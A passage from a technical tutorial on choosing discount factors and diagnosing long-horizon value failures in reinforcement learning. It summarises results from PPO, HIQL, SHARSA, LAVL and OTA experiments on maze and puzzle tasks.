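$$\frac{\gamma_{eval}-\gamma}{(1-\gamma_{eval})(1-\gamma)}R_{max}+\frac{2R_{max}}{(1-\gamma)^2}\sqrt{\frac{1}{2n}\log\frac{2|S||A||\Pi|}{\delta}}$$

where $R_{max}$ is the largest reward, n is the number of samples for each state and action, |S| and |A| are the numbers of states and actions, and |Π| is the number of candidate policies. The left-hand term is the cost of being short-sighted and falls to zero as γ approaches $\gamma_{eval}$. The right-hand term is the cost of an inaccurate model and grows with γ. Going from γ = 0.9 to 0.99 multiplies $1/(1-\gamma)^2$ by 100, so keeping that term constant would take 10,000 times as much data, even with no increase in |Π|.

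The bound shows which direction to adjust γ but is too loose to determine its value. With $\gamma_{eval}$ = 0.99 and γ = 0.9, the left-hand term alone allows a loss of 90 times the largest reward, while no policy can earn more than 100 times that reward. The experiments are more informative. Jiang and colleagues generated 1,000 random environments with ten states each and planned using between 5 and 50 ten-step recordings. On average, the best γ was well below 0.99 for every amount of data and rose as the data increased.

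Those environments have rewards in every state, so a short-sighted agent can still do reasonably well. In a task whose only reward is 1,000 steps away, a low γ removes almost all the signal. The performance lost by using a shorter horizon therefore depends on the environment. Jiang, Singh and Tewari (2016), in *On Structural Properties of MDPs that Bound Loss Due to Shallow Planning*, identify properties of the rewards and transitions that limit this loss when the model is accurate.

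Amit and colleagues explain the benefit of a lower γ differently. They prove that TD learning with a reduced γ gives exactly the same network weights as TD learning with the full discount factor, $\gamma_e$, plus a penalty on the squared value. (The equivalence also requires rescaling the rewards and the learning rate.) The weight of the penalty is

$$\lambda=\frac{\gamma_e-\gamma}{2\gamma}$$

so lowering γ from 0.99 to 0.95 amounts to a penalty of about 0.021 times the squared value. Penalties of this kind, known as regularisation, are a standard way to stop a network from fitting accidents of its training data. This one acts more strongly on states that appear often in the data and not at all on states that never appear.

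In experiments on random 4 × 4 grids, a lower discount factor γ helped most when there was little data, when the data was spread evenly over the states, and when the agent moved slowly from one part of the grid to another. Amit and colleagues then trained simulated robots with TD3, a method that learns a critic and a policy together, using at most 200,000 steps of experience. Discount factors around 0.99 worked best with the full 200,000 steps. With less data, lower ones generally worked better, such as γ = 0.8 for a four-legged robot.

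They also kept γ at 0.999 and penalised the size of the critic's weights instead. This sometimes worked better than lowering γ and sometimes worse. For a task with a distant reward, the penalty is more attractive because it can reduce overfitting without shortening the horizon.

### Training PPO without a discount

*Challenges to Solving Combinatorially Hard Long-Horizon Deep RL Tasks* (Li, Toro Icarte and colleagues, 2022) tests the benefits and drawbacks of discounting on tasks of up to 2,000 steps. In one, a simulated robot must visit 15 zones as quickly as possible. In another, each zone also has its own deadline, and the episode ends if the robot misses a deadline. In a third, the robot must turn six zones the same colour by driving over them. The agent receives rewards along the way, so it can learn before it finds a complete solution.

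Li and colleagues trained PPO with γ = 0.99, 0.9975 and 1 and scored every agent on its undiscounted return. Lower discount factors gave better final results on all three tasks, even though γ = 1 optimizes exactly the return used for scoring. PPO has a separate parameter, λ, that balances observed rewards against estimated values, but it didn't prevent the poor results at γ = 1. When Li and colleagues ran the same policy repeatedly from the same starting state, the variance of the undiscounted return grew drastically with episode length, while the variance of the return discounted at γ = 0.99 stayed fairly low.

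They then changed the critic to predict both the average return and its standard deviation. The critic makes smaller updates where the predicted standard deviation is large, so a few unusual episodes distort its predictions less. With this change, PPO at γ = 1 matched or beat ordinary PPO with discounting on every task, and did much better on the task with deadlines, though it generally needed more experience to reach these results. The same change gave no benefit at γ = 0.99, which supports the idea that variance was the main obstacle at γ = 1.

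The discounted agents also had the wrong objective. Li and colleagues compared ordinary PPO at γ = 0.99 with a stronger undiscounted agent that chose which zone to visit next. On the task with deadlines, PPO had the higher discounted return, which it was trained to maximize, but the lower undiscounted return, which mattered more for the task.

No single discount factor stands out as best in more recent results. *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Dynamic Algorithm Configuration* (2025) trains a DQN-style agent to adjust the settings of an evolutionary search algorithm. With one form of the reward, γ = 0.9998 and γ = 1 were among the two most robust settings on three of four problem sizes. With another form, higher discount factors tended to make the search slower. The paper describes a trade-off between covering a long horizon and learning stably.

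More noise can call for a higher γ. *Acceleration of crystal structure relaxation with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) uses TD3 to move atoms towards a stable arrangement. With a lot of exploration noise, a higher γ made learning more stable, and with little noise, a lower γ worked better. The paper's explanation is that a long horizon makes the agent less sensitive to noisy immediate rewards. A lower γ can't reduce that noise because it only discounts later rewards.

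Goal-conditioned agents often have a second γ that sets how far ahead in a recording the training goals lie. With γ = 0.99, the average goal is about 100 steps ahead if the recording is long enough. In *An Informational Curse of Horizon in Goal-Conditioned Policy Learning*, Zhou, Dong and Kao (2026) varied this γ on four OGBench manipulation tasks. During testing, a perfect planner gave the policy a series of nearby subgoals, so it never had to aim for a distant one. Policies trained to imitate the recorded actions still got much worse at reaching these subgoals when their training goals were more distant. Performance fell less for policies trained by reinforcement learning. If a program uses the same γ for discounting and for choosing training goals, the two effects are impossible to separate, so it is safer to use two separate values.

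### Several discounts at once

A network can learn values for several discount factors from the same experience. Fedus and colleagues combine such values to approximate hyperbolic discounting, in which a reward t steps away has a weight of 1/(1+kt) for some positive k. This weighting is right for an agent that doesn't know its risk of being cut off and considers high risks exponentially less likely than low ones. At long range, the weight also shrinks by a much smaller proportion per step than it does with exponential discounting, so distant rewards keep more of their weight. With k = 0.01, the difference in weight between rewards 1,000 and 1,001 steps away is about 190 times as large as with γ = 0.99.

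At long range, that larger difference comes almost entirely from the values with γ close to 1, so their errors limit the combined value too. Hyperbolic discounting can also make an agent reverse its preference, favoring a later, larger reward when both are distant and the earlier, smaller one when it is close.

Fedus and colleagues unexpectedly found that learning several values at once often improved Rainbow, a strong Atari agent descended from DQN, even without hyperbolic discounting. They regard learning the extra values as an auxiliary task, additional training that helps the network form useful internal features. *Adaptive Multi-Horizon Reinforcement Learning* (2026) continues this line of work.

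*Separating value functions across time-scales* (Romoff, Henderson and colleagues, 2019) presents TD(Δ), a method that builds a long-horizon value from short-horizon ones. It learns the value for the smallest γ and the difference between the values for each γ and the next. For a state 20 steps from a reward of 1, the values with γ = 0.9, 0.95 and 0.975 are 0.122, 0.358 and 0.603. The network would learn 0.122 and the differences 0.237 and 0.244, which add up to 0.603. By default, each γ has twice the effective horizon of the one before.

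Each difference has its own version of the Bellman equation:

$$W_z(s)=\mathbb{E}\big[(\gamma_z-\gamma_{z-1})\,V_{\gamma_{z-1}}(s')+\gamma_z W_z(s')\big]$$

Here $W_z$ is the difference between the values for $\gamma_z$ and $\gamma_{z-1}$, and the shorter-horizon value replaces the reward. The short-horizon parts can be learned quickly from few observed rewards, while the longer-horizon parts use longer n-step returns.

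Romoff and colleagues prove that splitting the value produces exactly the same values as ordinary TD learning when the estimator is linear and every part has matching settings. Any gain therefore comes from treating the parts differently, or from how a nonlinear network and its optimiser respond to the split. Romoff and colleagues report improvements mainly in Atari games with frequent rewards. When the only reward is far away, the short-horizon parts are close to zero and contribute almost nothing. *Composite Q-learning* (2019), which adapts the method to TD3, adds that its n-step targets are hard to use when the data come from a different policy, as they usually do in offline learning.

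### Changing γ during training

Another option is to start with a low γ and raise it during training. Romoff and colleagues mention that OpenAI did this in 2018 to get learning started for its Dota 2 agent, OpenAI Five. The results on limited data give one reason to do this, because an agent that collects experience as it trains can use a longer horizon later, when it has more data. That reason doesn't apply to offline learning, where the amount of data is fixed.

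Lutter, Belousov and colleagues (2019), in *HJB Optimal Feedback Control with Deep Differential Value Functions and Action Constraints*, give a different reason for weakening the discounting during training. They train a value for a robot with known dynamics, using a continuous-time version of the Bellman equation. This equation can have several solutions, some of which lead to bad policies. With extremely strong discounting, the only finite solution is a value of zero everywhere. They start near that solution and weaken the discounting gradually, so that the network follows the correct solution as it changes. The ordinary Bellman equation with γ below 1 and bounded rewards has only one solution, so this benefit doesn't carry over to most of the agents discussed here.

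Every increase in γ also changes the values the network has already learned. Going from γ = 0.99 to 0.995 raises the correct value at 100 steps from 0.366 to 0.606. With a reward of −1 per step, it doubles the range of values. An abrupt increase can therefore undo some earlier training, so it is safer to make small increases and let the values settle between them.

*AdaGamma* (2026) trains a network to set a separate discount factor for each state. Because this training alone can lead to a degenerate solution, the method adds an objective that keeps the discounts consistent with observed returns. It works with PPO and with soft actor-critic (SAC), another common method that trains a policy and a critic. The paper reports better trade-offs between reward and safety, and positive results from a four-week trial at the delivery company JD Logistics. It reports only competitive performance on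 classic control tasks.

### A procedure for picking γ

Task length gives a starting value for the discount factor. A few training runs can then refine it, since no formula covers all of these effects.

1. Find the lowest γ that still makes the intended behaviour optimal. For a cost now and a benefit n steps later, $\gamma^n$ must exceed the cost divided by the benefit. Check risky shortcuts in the same way. A single goal with no other rewards and no chance events sets no minimum.

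2. Estimate the number of steps, d, from the farthest starting point to the reward, and begin with γ = d/(d+1). For a 1,000-step task that is about 0.999. If the minimum from the previous step is higher, start there.

3. Train with several effective horizons, for example 1,000, 500, 250 and 125 steps, which correspond to γ = 0.999, 0.998, 0.996 and 0.992. Include shorter ones if data are scarce and rewards are frequent. Compare the agents by success rate or undiscounted return, never by their own values or training losses, whose scale depends on γ. Without access to the environment, a small problem allows cross-validation: fit a model to part of the data, plan with each γ, and score the policies in a model fitted to the rest. This came close to the best fixed γ at every data size in the experiments by Jiang and colleagues, although they warn that small validation sets can bias it.

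4. If a short horizon wins, try to fix the long-horizon critic before giving up on it. Penalise large weights if it overfits, or have it predict the spread of returns if they vary widely. For rare positive rewards, logarithmic training may make a lower γ workable. A table doesn't need it, since it can learn small gaps and large ones equally well.

5. Compare the critic's error between neighbouring states with the largest gradient available at the required distance, about 1/(e·d) of the span. If the error is larger even after these changes, another γ won't solve the problem, and treating several steps as one is a better option.

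## Finding where a trained value fails, and why

An agent with good enough values can still fail on a long task if its policy can't follow them. If the values are at fault, the cause may be discounting, errors that built up during training, or a network that treats distant states as near because they look alike. These problems need different fixes, so it helps to find the distance from the reward at which the values stop working, then change one possible cause at a time.

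### Locating the failure

The basic measurement is the network's value for each state along a near-optimal path to a goal. Ahn and colleagues used it to find that learned values often stop rising correctly beyond a certain distance from the goal. Raw values are hard to compare at long range because they are all just above −1/(1−γ), so Ahn and colleagues, like Opryshko and colleagues, converted each value into an estimated distance of $\log_\gamma\big(1+(1-\gamma)V\big)$ steps. With γ = 0.99, values of −99, −99.9 and −99.99 correspond to 458, 687 and 916 steps. The conversion keeps the states in the same order, so it makes mistakes visible without creating or hiding any. At this γ, a value of −100 or lower has no finite distance, which is a sign of error if the agent can reach the goal from that state.

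The next step is to compare states that are k steps apart on the path and count how often the later one has the higher value. For a path of T steps, the order consistency ratio is

$$r^c=\frac{1}{T-k+1}\sum_{t=0}^{T-k}\mathbf{1}\big[V(s_{t+k},g)>V(s_t,g)\big]$$

where the bracket counts as 1 if the inequality holds and 0 if it doesn't. A value that ordered states at random would score about 0.5. The best choice of k is the spacing at which the agent itself compares states. Ahn and colleagues were testing HIQL, a two-level method in which one policy picks subgoals and another acts to reach them, so they used its subgoal spacing of 25 or 100 steps, depending on the robot. HIQL's subgoal chooser learns by imitating the recordings, with more weight on subgoals that raise the value. When two states are in the wrong order, a good subgoal gets less weight than it would if it made no progress at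 all.

The table gives the ratios, averaged over five paths per dataset. The middle column is for HIQL with a higher discount factor, and the last column is for a value that Ahn and colleagues trained by treating several steps as one.

| Dataset | HIQL | HIQL, higher γ | Several steps as one |
|---|---|---|---|
| AntMaze large, explore | 0.75 | 0.76 | 0.97 |
| AntMaze giant, stitch | 0.91 | 0.79 | 0.94 |
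| HumanoidMaze large, stitch | 0.76 | 0.75 | 0.89 |
| HumanoidMaze giant, stitch | 0.71 | 0.72 | 0.94 |

A high ratio can be misleading because it averages over the whole path. Suppose a value orders every pair correctly up to some distance and only half of them beyond it. A ratio of 0.71 would then mean that 58% of the path is unusable, and a ratio of 0.91 would mean that 18% is. In the giant AntMaze, HIQL's ratio was 0.91 but its success rate was only 2%, while the value with a ratio of 0.94 led to a success rate of 37%. An agent that has to cross one badly ordered stretch can get stuck there, however good the values are elsewhere. Plotting the share of correctly ordered pairs against distance from the goal is therefore more useful. The distance at which that share approaches one half is the value's practical reach at that spacing.

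The measurement covers only states on good paths. The learned value may be much less reliable once an agent leaves those paths, so the check is worth repeating from states where failed attempts ended.

### Is the value at fault, or the policy?

Ahn and colleagues next tested which of HIQL's two policies was failing. They kept the low-level policy, which produces the motor commands, and replaced the subgoal chooser with an oracle that always picks the centre of the next maze cell on the shortest path. HIQL succeeded in less than 20% of attempts on many of the eight difficult maze tasks they tried, but with the oracle the success rate rose to around 90%.

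This shows that the low-level policy was not the main problem. It can take the robot through a whole maze if something else supplies the route, so the short-range values it learned from must have been good enough. Ahn and colleagues conclude that the long-range values cause the failure. They argue that the learning rule can't be the problem, because both policies learn by the same weighted imitation and it works for the low-level one.

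The oracle test alone doesn't support that conclusion. The oracle replaced both the chooser and the values behind it, and it had a map, so we can't tell from its success which of the two was failing. The chooser may have been at fault, since its task is harder than the low-level policy's. The right subgoal for a goal on the far side of a maze depends on the layout of the whole maze. A policy can also lose information about a distant goal even when the values are correct.

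A better test keeps the chooser's learning rule and changes only the value it learns from. Kang, Kim and Oh ran this test on HIQL in *Latent Representation Alignment for Offline Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning* (2026), replacing its value with one from a differently built network. The success rate rose from nearly 0% to over 80% on two maze datasets, so the long-range values were the main obstacle, at least in those mazes.

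When there are no subgoals to replace, a similar check is possible on a small task with a few discrete actions. If the trained policy fails but an agent that always takes the action with the highest estimated value succeeds, the problem is in how the policy learns from the values.

### Does a higher discount factor restore the order?

If discounting alone hides the right order, raising the discount factor γ should bring it back. Ahn and colleagues tried this in HIQL by replacing γ with $\gamma^{1/n}$, which makes the effective horizon about n times as long. They used n = 15 for AntMaze and n = 20 for HumanoidMaze. If the original γ is 0.99, the new one for AntMaze is about 0.9993. The difference in value between states 975 and 1,000 steps from the goal then grows roughly 700-fold, from about 0.001% of the span to about 0.9%.

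The measured order hardly changed (middle column of the table). Three of the four ratios moved by 0.01, and the ratio for the giant AntMaze fell from 0.91 to 0.79, while its success rate fell from 2% to 0%. If the error had stayed small, a signal 700 times as large should have helped, so either the error was already too large for the stronger signal to overcome or it grew with the horizon.

Ahn and colleagues also trained HIQL's subgoal chooser with values from QRL, which estimates distances without a discount. In the giant AntMaze with navigate data, the success rate was 76%, compared with 65% for HIQL's own value. In the giant HumanoidMaze, it was 12% with either value. They attribute the poor HumanoidMaze result to QRL's training objective, which is hard to optimise when the state has many dimensions. Removing the discount can therefore help, but only if the undiscounted value can be learnt.

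### A failure without any discounting

In *Horizon Reduction Makes RL Scalable*, Park, Frans and colleagues (2025) produced the same kind of failure with γ = 1, so discounting can't have caused it. Their test task, combination-lock, has between 256 and 4,096 states in a fixed order. In each state, one of two actions is correct and moves the agent to the next state, while the other sends it back to the start. The agent gets a reward of −1 at each step until it reaches the final state. The order and the correct actions are chosen at random, so the agent has to memorise them.

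They trained two versions of DQN, one with the ordinary 1-step target and the other with a 64-step return:

$$y=\sum_{i=0}^{63} r(s_{h+i},a_{h+i})+\max_a \bar Q(s_{h+64},a)$$

Here $\bar Q$ is a slowly updated copy of the network, called the target network, which both versions use to make training more stable. With 4,096 states, the value at the start depends on a chain of about 4,095 estimates in the 1-step version, but only about 64 in the other.

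Each version trained for 5 million updates on data that suited it, so poor exploration couldn't explain a failure. The 1-step learner's data included every state and action equally often. The 64-step learner's data contained runs of 64 correct or 64 incorrect actions from random starting states.

As the lock got longer, the 1-step version's success rate fell faster. The two versions had similar TD errors, but Park and colleagues compared the estimates with the true values and found much larger errors in the 1-step version. These errors grew with distance from the end of the lock.

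A small TD error can coexist with a large error in the value because the training target is itself an estimate. Suppose every estimate is too high by 0.1 compared with its target. One step from the end the value is off by 0.1, two steps away it is off by 0.2, and d steps away the total error is

$$0.1\times d$$

If each link in the chain adds an error of 0.1, the total reaches about 410 over 4,096 single steps. With 64-step returns, the chain has only 64 links and the total is 6.4. Discounting also limits the total because it shrinks the inherited error at each step. With γ = 0.99, the total could never exceed 0.1/(1−γ) = 10. Lowering γ reduces the accumulated error but also makes the value gradient fade sooner, which is one reason a change in γ alone is hard to interpret.

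Park and colleagues then tried to improve 1-step learning with larger networks, lower learning rates and slower updates to the target network, but the success rate and the error barely improved, if at all. The 64-step version did much better with the default network. Park and colleagues acknowledge that 1-step learning might still work on the task with a far larger network and a very low learning rate, but argue that the resources required would make it impractical over long horizons.

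#### What the lock experiment leaves open

The errors against the true values are stronger evidence than the success rates, because longer locks are harder for any learner. An agent has to get every answer right to open the lock. If each answer were independently correct 99.9% of the time, it would open a 256-state lock 77% of the time and a 4,096-state lock less than 2% of the time.

The data may also have given the 64-step version an advantage. In the first state, the correct action is only one step better than the wrong one. If the data are as the paper describes, a run of 64 wrong actions leaves the agent at the start with a total reward of −64. The 64-step learner would therefore learn a gap of 64 between the two actions instead of the true gap of 1, which makes the correct action easier to identify. This can't explain its smaller error against the true values, because learning the wrong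 gap would only increase that error.

A large accumulated error doesn't always mislead the agent, either. If every estimate along a single path is 0.1 above its target, neighbouring values differ by 0.9 instead of 1, but their order is still correct. The accumulated error matters more when the agent compares states whose values come from separate chains, such as two corridors at a junction. Suppose the corridors are 500 and 520 steps long, with true values of −500 and −520. If the estimates drift by 0.05 per step, down in the shorter corridor and up in the longer one, they reach −525 and −494, and the agent takes the longer route. A diagnosis should therefore check the order of the values at junctions as well as along a path.

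### The same comparison with a billion transitions

The combination lock is artificial, so Park and colleagues ran a similar comparison on four simulated robot tasks based on OGBench. In one, a robot arm rearranges eight blocks; in two others, it solves "Lights Out" puzzles with 20 and 24 buttons; and in the last, a humanoid crosses the giant maze. The datasets ranged from 1 million transitions to 1 billion, about 1,000 times the standard size. The agents received exact measurements instead of images, and the researchers removed some test goals that might have required behaviour unlike the recordings.

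They compared four standard methods. Flow BC uses a generative model to imitate the recorded actions and learns no value. Implicit Q-learning (IQL) estimates the value of the better actions in the data. Contrastive RL (CRL) learns which states tend to follow one another in the recordings, without bootstrapping. SAC+BC combines soft actor-critic with a penalty for departing from the recorded actions.

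Other methods shorten the horizon. The n-step version of SAC+BC uses 25- or 50-step returns. Hierarchical flow BC imitates recorded subgoals and the actions that led to them, again without a value. HIQL learns a 1-step value but acts through subgoals. SHARSA, which Park and colleagues introduced in the same paper, combines subgoals with n-step returns.

The table gives success rates in percent at the end of training. The maze results are for 100 million transitions and the others for 1 billion.

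| Method | Eight blocks | 20 buttons | 24 buttons | Giant humanoid maze |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flow BC | 0 | 0 | 0 | 6 |
| IQL | 0 | 19 | 12 | 17 |
| CRL | 0 | 19 | 12 | 76 |
| SAC+BC | 0 | 16 | 16 | 36 |
| n-step SAC+BC | 0 | 71 | 36 | 91 |
| Hierarchical flow BC | 27 | 5 | 4 | 27 |
| HIQL | 22 | 10 | 10 | 76 |
| SHARSA | 21 | 96 | 71 | 53 |
| Double SHARSA | 16 | 98 | 72 | 68 |

More data barely helped the standard methods on the 20-button puzzle. SAC+BC scored 17% with 1 million transitions and 16% with 1 billion. These averages don't show how much results differed between goals. With the largest dataset, it reached one of the five test goals 79% of the time and never reached the other four. Success rates for individual goals, sorted by distance, are therefore an easy first check on any trained agent.

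The comparison between SAC+BC and its n-step version is the closest to the lock experiment. Both methods use γ = 0.999 and the same networks, and choose one action at a time. Correct values would fade at the same rate in either method, so a steeper value gradient can't explain why the n-step version scored 71% on the 20-button puzzle. The longer returns do need enough data, since the n-step version scored 0% on that puzzle with 1 million transitions.

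Rewards also travel back faster with n-step returns, so the 1-step version might have just needed more training. Park and colleagues tested this by training SAC+BC five times as long, for 25 million updates. It improved in the humanoid maze but not significantly on the other three tasks. Slow learning may explain part of the failure in the maze, but it explains the failure on the puzzles poorly.

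The block task has a different problem: the flat policy, which has to choose each action directly for a distant goal, fails even when the value improves. Shortening the value's horizon left the success rate at 0%, whereas imitating subgoals raised it to 27% without any learned value. Because the policy's failure hides any improvement in the value, testing only n-step returns on this task can't show whether accumulated error matters.

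### Other repairs that Park and colleagues tried

Most of the obvious alternatives helped less than shortening the horizon. On the billion-transition datasets, Park and colleagues enlarged SAC+BC's networks by up to 35 times, to 591 million parameters, which took eight days to train. Performance improved somewhat on some tasks but often levelled off, and sometimes got worse. Transformers helped on some tasks but often fell well short of the methods with shorter horizons. A more flexible policy, ten value networks instead of two, and different learning rates or target-network update rates did not help substantially. Larger training batches and a penalty on large weights helped only in the humanoid maze.

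The training loss already offset some of the effect of discounting. SAC+BC's critic received a reward of +1 at the goal, and its network output the log-odds of the value, $\ln\big(V/(1-V)\big)$. When V is small, this is close to ln V, so distant states are easier to tell apart, much as in logarithmic Q-learning. Park and colleagues found this loss worked better than the usual squared error, but SAC+BC still failed on most of the goals.

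They tested the standard methods on easier versions with two blocks or 16 buttons, using recordings made by the same program, to check that the data weren't at fault. The methods generally improved with more data on these versions, which makes a mistake in the code or a basic gap in the recordings less likely. However, this doesn't show that length alone causes the failures on the harder tasks, because those tasks also have far more situations to learn. A 16-button puzzle has 65,536 possible patterns, while a 24-button puzzle has nearly 17 million.

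### How SHARSA shortens both horizons

Park and colleagues designed SHARSA to use as few components as possible. At each step it proposes 32 subgoals by imitating where recorded behaviour led n steps later, scores them with a learned value and picks the best. A second policy then imitates the actions that led to such a subgoal in the recordings. For a subgoal $s_{h+n}$ and final goal g, the value learns from the target

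$$\sum_{i=0}^{n-1}\gamma^i r(s_{h+i},g)+\gamma^n V(s_{h+n},g)$$

SHARSA uses a form of SARSA, a type of TD learning that estimates the value of the behaviour in the data instead of the best possible behaviour. It improves on that behaviour only by choosing among 32 proposed subgoals. Double SHARSA also learns a short-range value and uses it to choose among 32 possible actions. The discount factor for this value is 1−1/n, where n is the number of steps to the subgoal, so its effective horizon is n steps.

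Sampling subgoals avoids adjusting them in small steps using derivatives, which is meaningless for a button that can only be on or off. When Park and colleagues replaced sampling with methods that use derivatives, performance fell, especially on the puzzles. Replacing SARSA with IQL didn't improve performance, which suggests that the benefit came from the shorter horizons rather than a more elaborate way of learning values.

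SHARSA and its double version were the only methods with substantial success on all four tasks, but no method mastered all of them. SHARSA improved unevenly with more data, and its success rate on the block task fell from 36% with 100 million transitions to 21% with 1 billion. The 24-button puzzle had one goal that no method reached.

Park and colleagues also note that the method reduces the accumulation of errors but doesn't eliminate it. With n = 50, a 3,000-step task still needs a chain of 60 estimates, and the chain would become long again for much longer tasks. The n-step returns also assume that the recorded behaviour is nearly optimal over short stretches. If a recording spends 50 steps going in a circle, the return counts the detour as a necessary part of the route. Double SHARSA only partly relaxes this assumption.

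### Values that leak through walls

A network can also assign the wrong value to a state when its estimate is based on how close the state looks to the goal, not how many steps away it is. Kang and colleagues plotted the values that GCIVL had learned from short recordings in the large AntMaze. States just across a wall from the goal had high values, even though the robot would have to walk a long way around to reach it. QRL's values followed the corridors correctly.

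GCIVL and QRL differ in both network and training rule. GCIVL trains an ordinary network by TD learning, while QRL uses constrained optimisation to train a network called IQE, whose outputs always satisfy the triangle inequality. Kang and colleagues swapped the networks to separate the two effects. GCIVL leaked much less with IQE, while QRL with an ordinary network became unstable and failed to learn useful values. They conclude that QRL's advantage in the maze comes from its network, and call faulty generalisation a fundamental bottleneck.

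The success rates support part of this claim. In mazes, IQE consistently improved GCIVL but didn't raise it to QRL's level, so the training rule must matter too. In manipulation tasks, IQE tended to make GCIVL worse, and QRL almost never succeeded. A network that generalises well in a maze can therefore be the wrong choice for moving blocks.

Kang and colleagues propose a less restrictive design. One network maps the state to a point, another maps the goal to a point, and the value is the negative distance between them:

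$$V(s,g)=-\lVert\varphi_S(s)-\varphi_G(g)\rVert_2$$

The network can learn to place points on opposite sides of a wall far apart, whatever their coordinates. Using separate maps for states and goals lets the distance from A to B differ from the distance from B to A. With GCIVL's training rule unchanged, this design did better than ordinary networks, IQE and two other designs across four datasets.

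The full method, LAVL, adds HIQL's two policies and a penalty on sudden changes in value between neighbouring states. The penalty applies only when the change exceeds a threshold of 1 plus (1−γ) times the size of the average value in the training batch. For correct values, the threshold lies between 1 and 2, rising as the goals get farther away. Under this reward, correct values change by at most 1 with each step towards the goal, so those steps incur no penalty. In the giant PointMaze, the penalty raised the success rate from 35% to 95%. Better generalisation across the maze was not enough there, because local fluctuations in the value could still mislead the agent.

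LAVL had the highest success rate on 20 of 22 OGBench datasets. Its average success rate was 94% in medium mazes and 85% in giant ones, while HIQL's fell from 87% to 21%. In the giant AntMaze with stitch data, LAVL reached 82% and HIQL 2%. LAVL's weakest result was 11%, with three blocks, but it still beat the other methods there.

### Can both explanations be right?

LAVL learns from 1-step targets with a discount factor below 1, so its chain of estimates is as long as HIQL's. Its success in giant mazes shows that a long chain doesn't always ruin a value. But Kang and colleagues found that Ahn and colleagues' value, which is trained on several steps at a time, did better than LAVL on HumanoidMaze with navigate data, by 83% to 74% in the large maze and 92% to 83% in the giant one, so shortening the chain evidently has benefits of its own.

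The two explanations are compatible because faulty generalisation can create an error and bootstrapping can then pass it on. If the network wrongly generalises a value from one side of a wall to the other, every estimate learned from that value picks up part of the error. Even the combination lock may involve both. The network receives each state as a binary code, and codes that differ in one digit can belong to opposite ends of the lock. A network that gives similar codes similar values will make errors, which 1-step learning then carries through thousands of estimates.

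The amount of data may affect which problem dominates. Kang and colleagues used OGBench's standard datasets, which leave larger gaps for a network to fill. Park and colleagues used up to a billion transitions with broad coverage, and more data alone didn't solve their tasks. This comparison is only suggestive, since the tasks and methods also differ. Kang and colleagues' main baselines don't include n-step SAC+BC or SHARSA, and the larger networks and transformers that Park and colleagues tried don't express the value as a distance.

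Anyone with a failing critic can run the missing comparison on their own task by training an ordinary network and a distance-based one, each with 1-step and with n-step targets, while keeping γ, the data and the policy's learning rule the same. If changing the network makes the larger difference, generalisation is the better place to start, but if changing the target does, accumulated error is the more likely cause.

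### Symptoms, causes and tests

The easiest checks, which come first, are the success rate for each goal, the order of the values along a path, and a plot of the values for one goal. The table lists what to test next.

| Symptom | Likely cause | Distinguishing test |
|---|---|---|
| Values rise correctly near the goal but become almost flat at long range | Discounting | Raise γ towards d/(d+1) and change nothing else. The order should improve at long range. |
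| TD error is small, but the error against true distances grows with distance | Accumulated error from bootstrapping | Train with n-step returns at the same γ. The error against true distances should fall. |
| States that look close to the goal but are many steps away have high values | Faulty generalisation | Change the network's design and keep the training rule. The misplaced high values should shrink. |
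| Values have the right order, but the agent still fails | The way the policy learns from the values | Supply correct nearby subgoals, or choose actions directly by their estimated values. |
| Correct subgoals rescue the agent | Long-range values or the subgoal chooser | Retrain the chooser with a different value and the same learning rule. An improvement points to the values. |
| Success is still rising when training ends | Unfinished training | Train several times as long before changing the method. |
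| The agent fails even when the goal is near | Missing data, a coding error or a weak low-level policy | Test a smaller version of the task with data collected in the same way. |

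## Training values that stay informative at long range

When the tests indicate that the long-range values are the problem, changing the policy won't help, and the agent has to learn its values differently. Most of the available methods shorten or eliminate the chain of estimates that a distant value depends on. They require different kinds of data, and a method that works well with long recordings can fail completely with short ones.

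### Counting several steps as one

The values that kept their order best in the earlier tests came from a method that Ahn and colleagues call option-aware temporally abstracted value learning, or OTA. From each state, OTA looks k recorded steps ahead, or to the goal if the recording gets there sooner. It treats the whole stretch as one transition, with one reward and one discount:

$$V(s_t,g)\;\leftarrow\; r(s_{t+k},g)+\gamma V(s_{t+k},g)$$

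The reward is −1 unless the stretch ends at the goal. With γ = 0.99 and k = 20, a goal 2,000 steps away counts as 100 transitions away. The correct value at that distance is about −63, whereas the ordinary value is so close to −100 that it can't be distinguished from the value at 2,100 steps.

OTA trains with an expectile loss, as HIQL does. This loss penalises an estimate more for being below its target than above it, so the value leans towards the better continuations in the recordings without considering unrecorded actions.

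An n-step return over the same $k$ steps discounts each step separately, so it multiplies the later estimate by $\gamma^k$ instead of $\gamma$. It shortens the chain of estimates as much as OTA does, but the correct values are the same as for one-step learning, so the value gradient still fades with distance. Replacing $\gamma$ with $\gamma^{1/k}$ in one-step learning slows the fading, as OTA does, but leaves the chain as long as before.

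If γ is rescaled to $\gamma^{1/k}$, a one-step value at distance d depends on $\gamma^{d/k}$, as OTA's value does. Apart from rounding to whole transitions, the two methods' correct values differ only by a constant factor of about k. If fading were the whole problem, the two methods should work about equally well. The table gives their success rates in percent.

| Dataset | HIQL | HIQL with $\gamma^{1/k}$ | OTA |
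|---|---|---|---|
| AntMaze large, explore | 4 | 3 | 75 |
| AntMaze giant, stitch | 2 | 0 | 37 |
| HumanoidMaze large, stitch | 28 | 22 | 57 |
| HumanoidMaze giant, stitch | 3 | 2 | 79 |

(Ahn and colleagues give two conflicting sets of scores for ordinary HIQL on the humanoid. These are the ones that agree with other papers.)

The constant factor could have affected the success rates, because HIQL's imitation weights grow exponentially with the advantage. But it can't have affected the order of the values, and that order didn't improve with $\gamma^{1/k}$ either. Ahn and colleagues conclude that changing the discount factor is no substitute for merging steps.

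OTA's gains grow with the size of the maze. In medium mazes with navigate or stitch data, both legged robots succeed about 90% of the time or more with either method. In the giant HumanoidMaze with navigate data, OTA raises the success rate from 12% to 92%. When a robot arm works from camera images, the gains are small, from 59% to 65% with two blocks and from 50% to 54% in Scene.

Some of the improvement comes from tuning. Ahn and colleagues tuned k (the distance to the subgoal) and the strength of the imitation weights separately for each task. Dutenhefner and colleagues report OTA's results with shared settings for everything except k. With those settings, its success rate on the giant HumanoidMaze with stitch data drops from 79% to 61%, still far above HIQL's 3%.

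Merging also loses detail, because all states within k steps of the goal look equally good. Ahn and colleagues found that the values were ordered more accurately as k increased, but less accurately again when k was too large. OTA limits this problem by using the merged value only to choose subgoals, while the policy that issues motor commands uses an ordinary one-step value.

### Learning values for several step sizes

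How many steps to merge depends on the distance to the goal. Dutenhefner and colleagues work this out for a state d steps from the goal and a subgoal that is Δ steps closer. The advantage of the subgoal is

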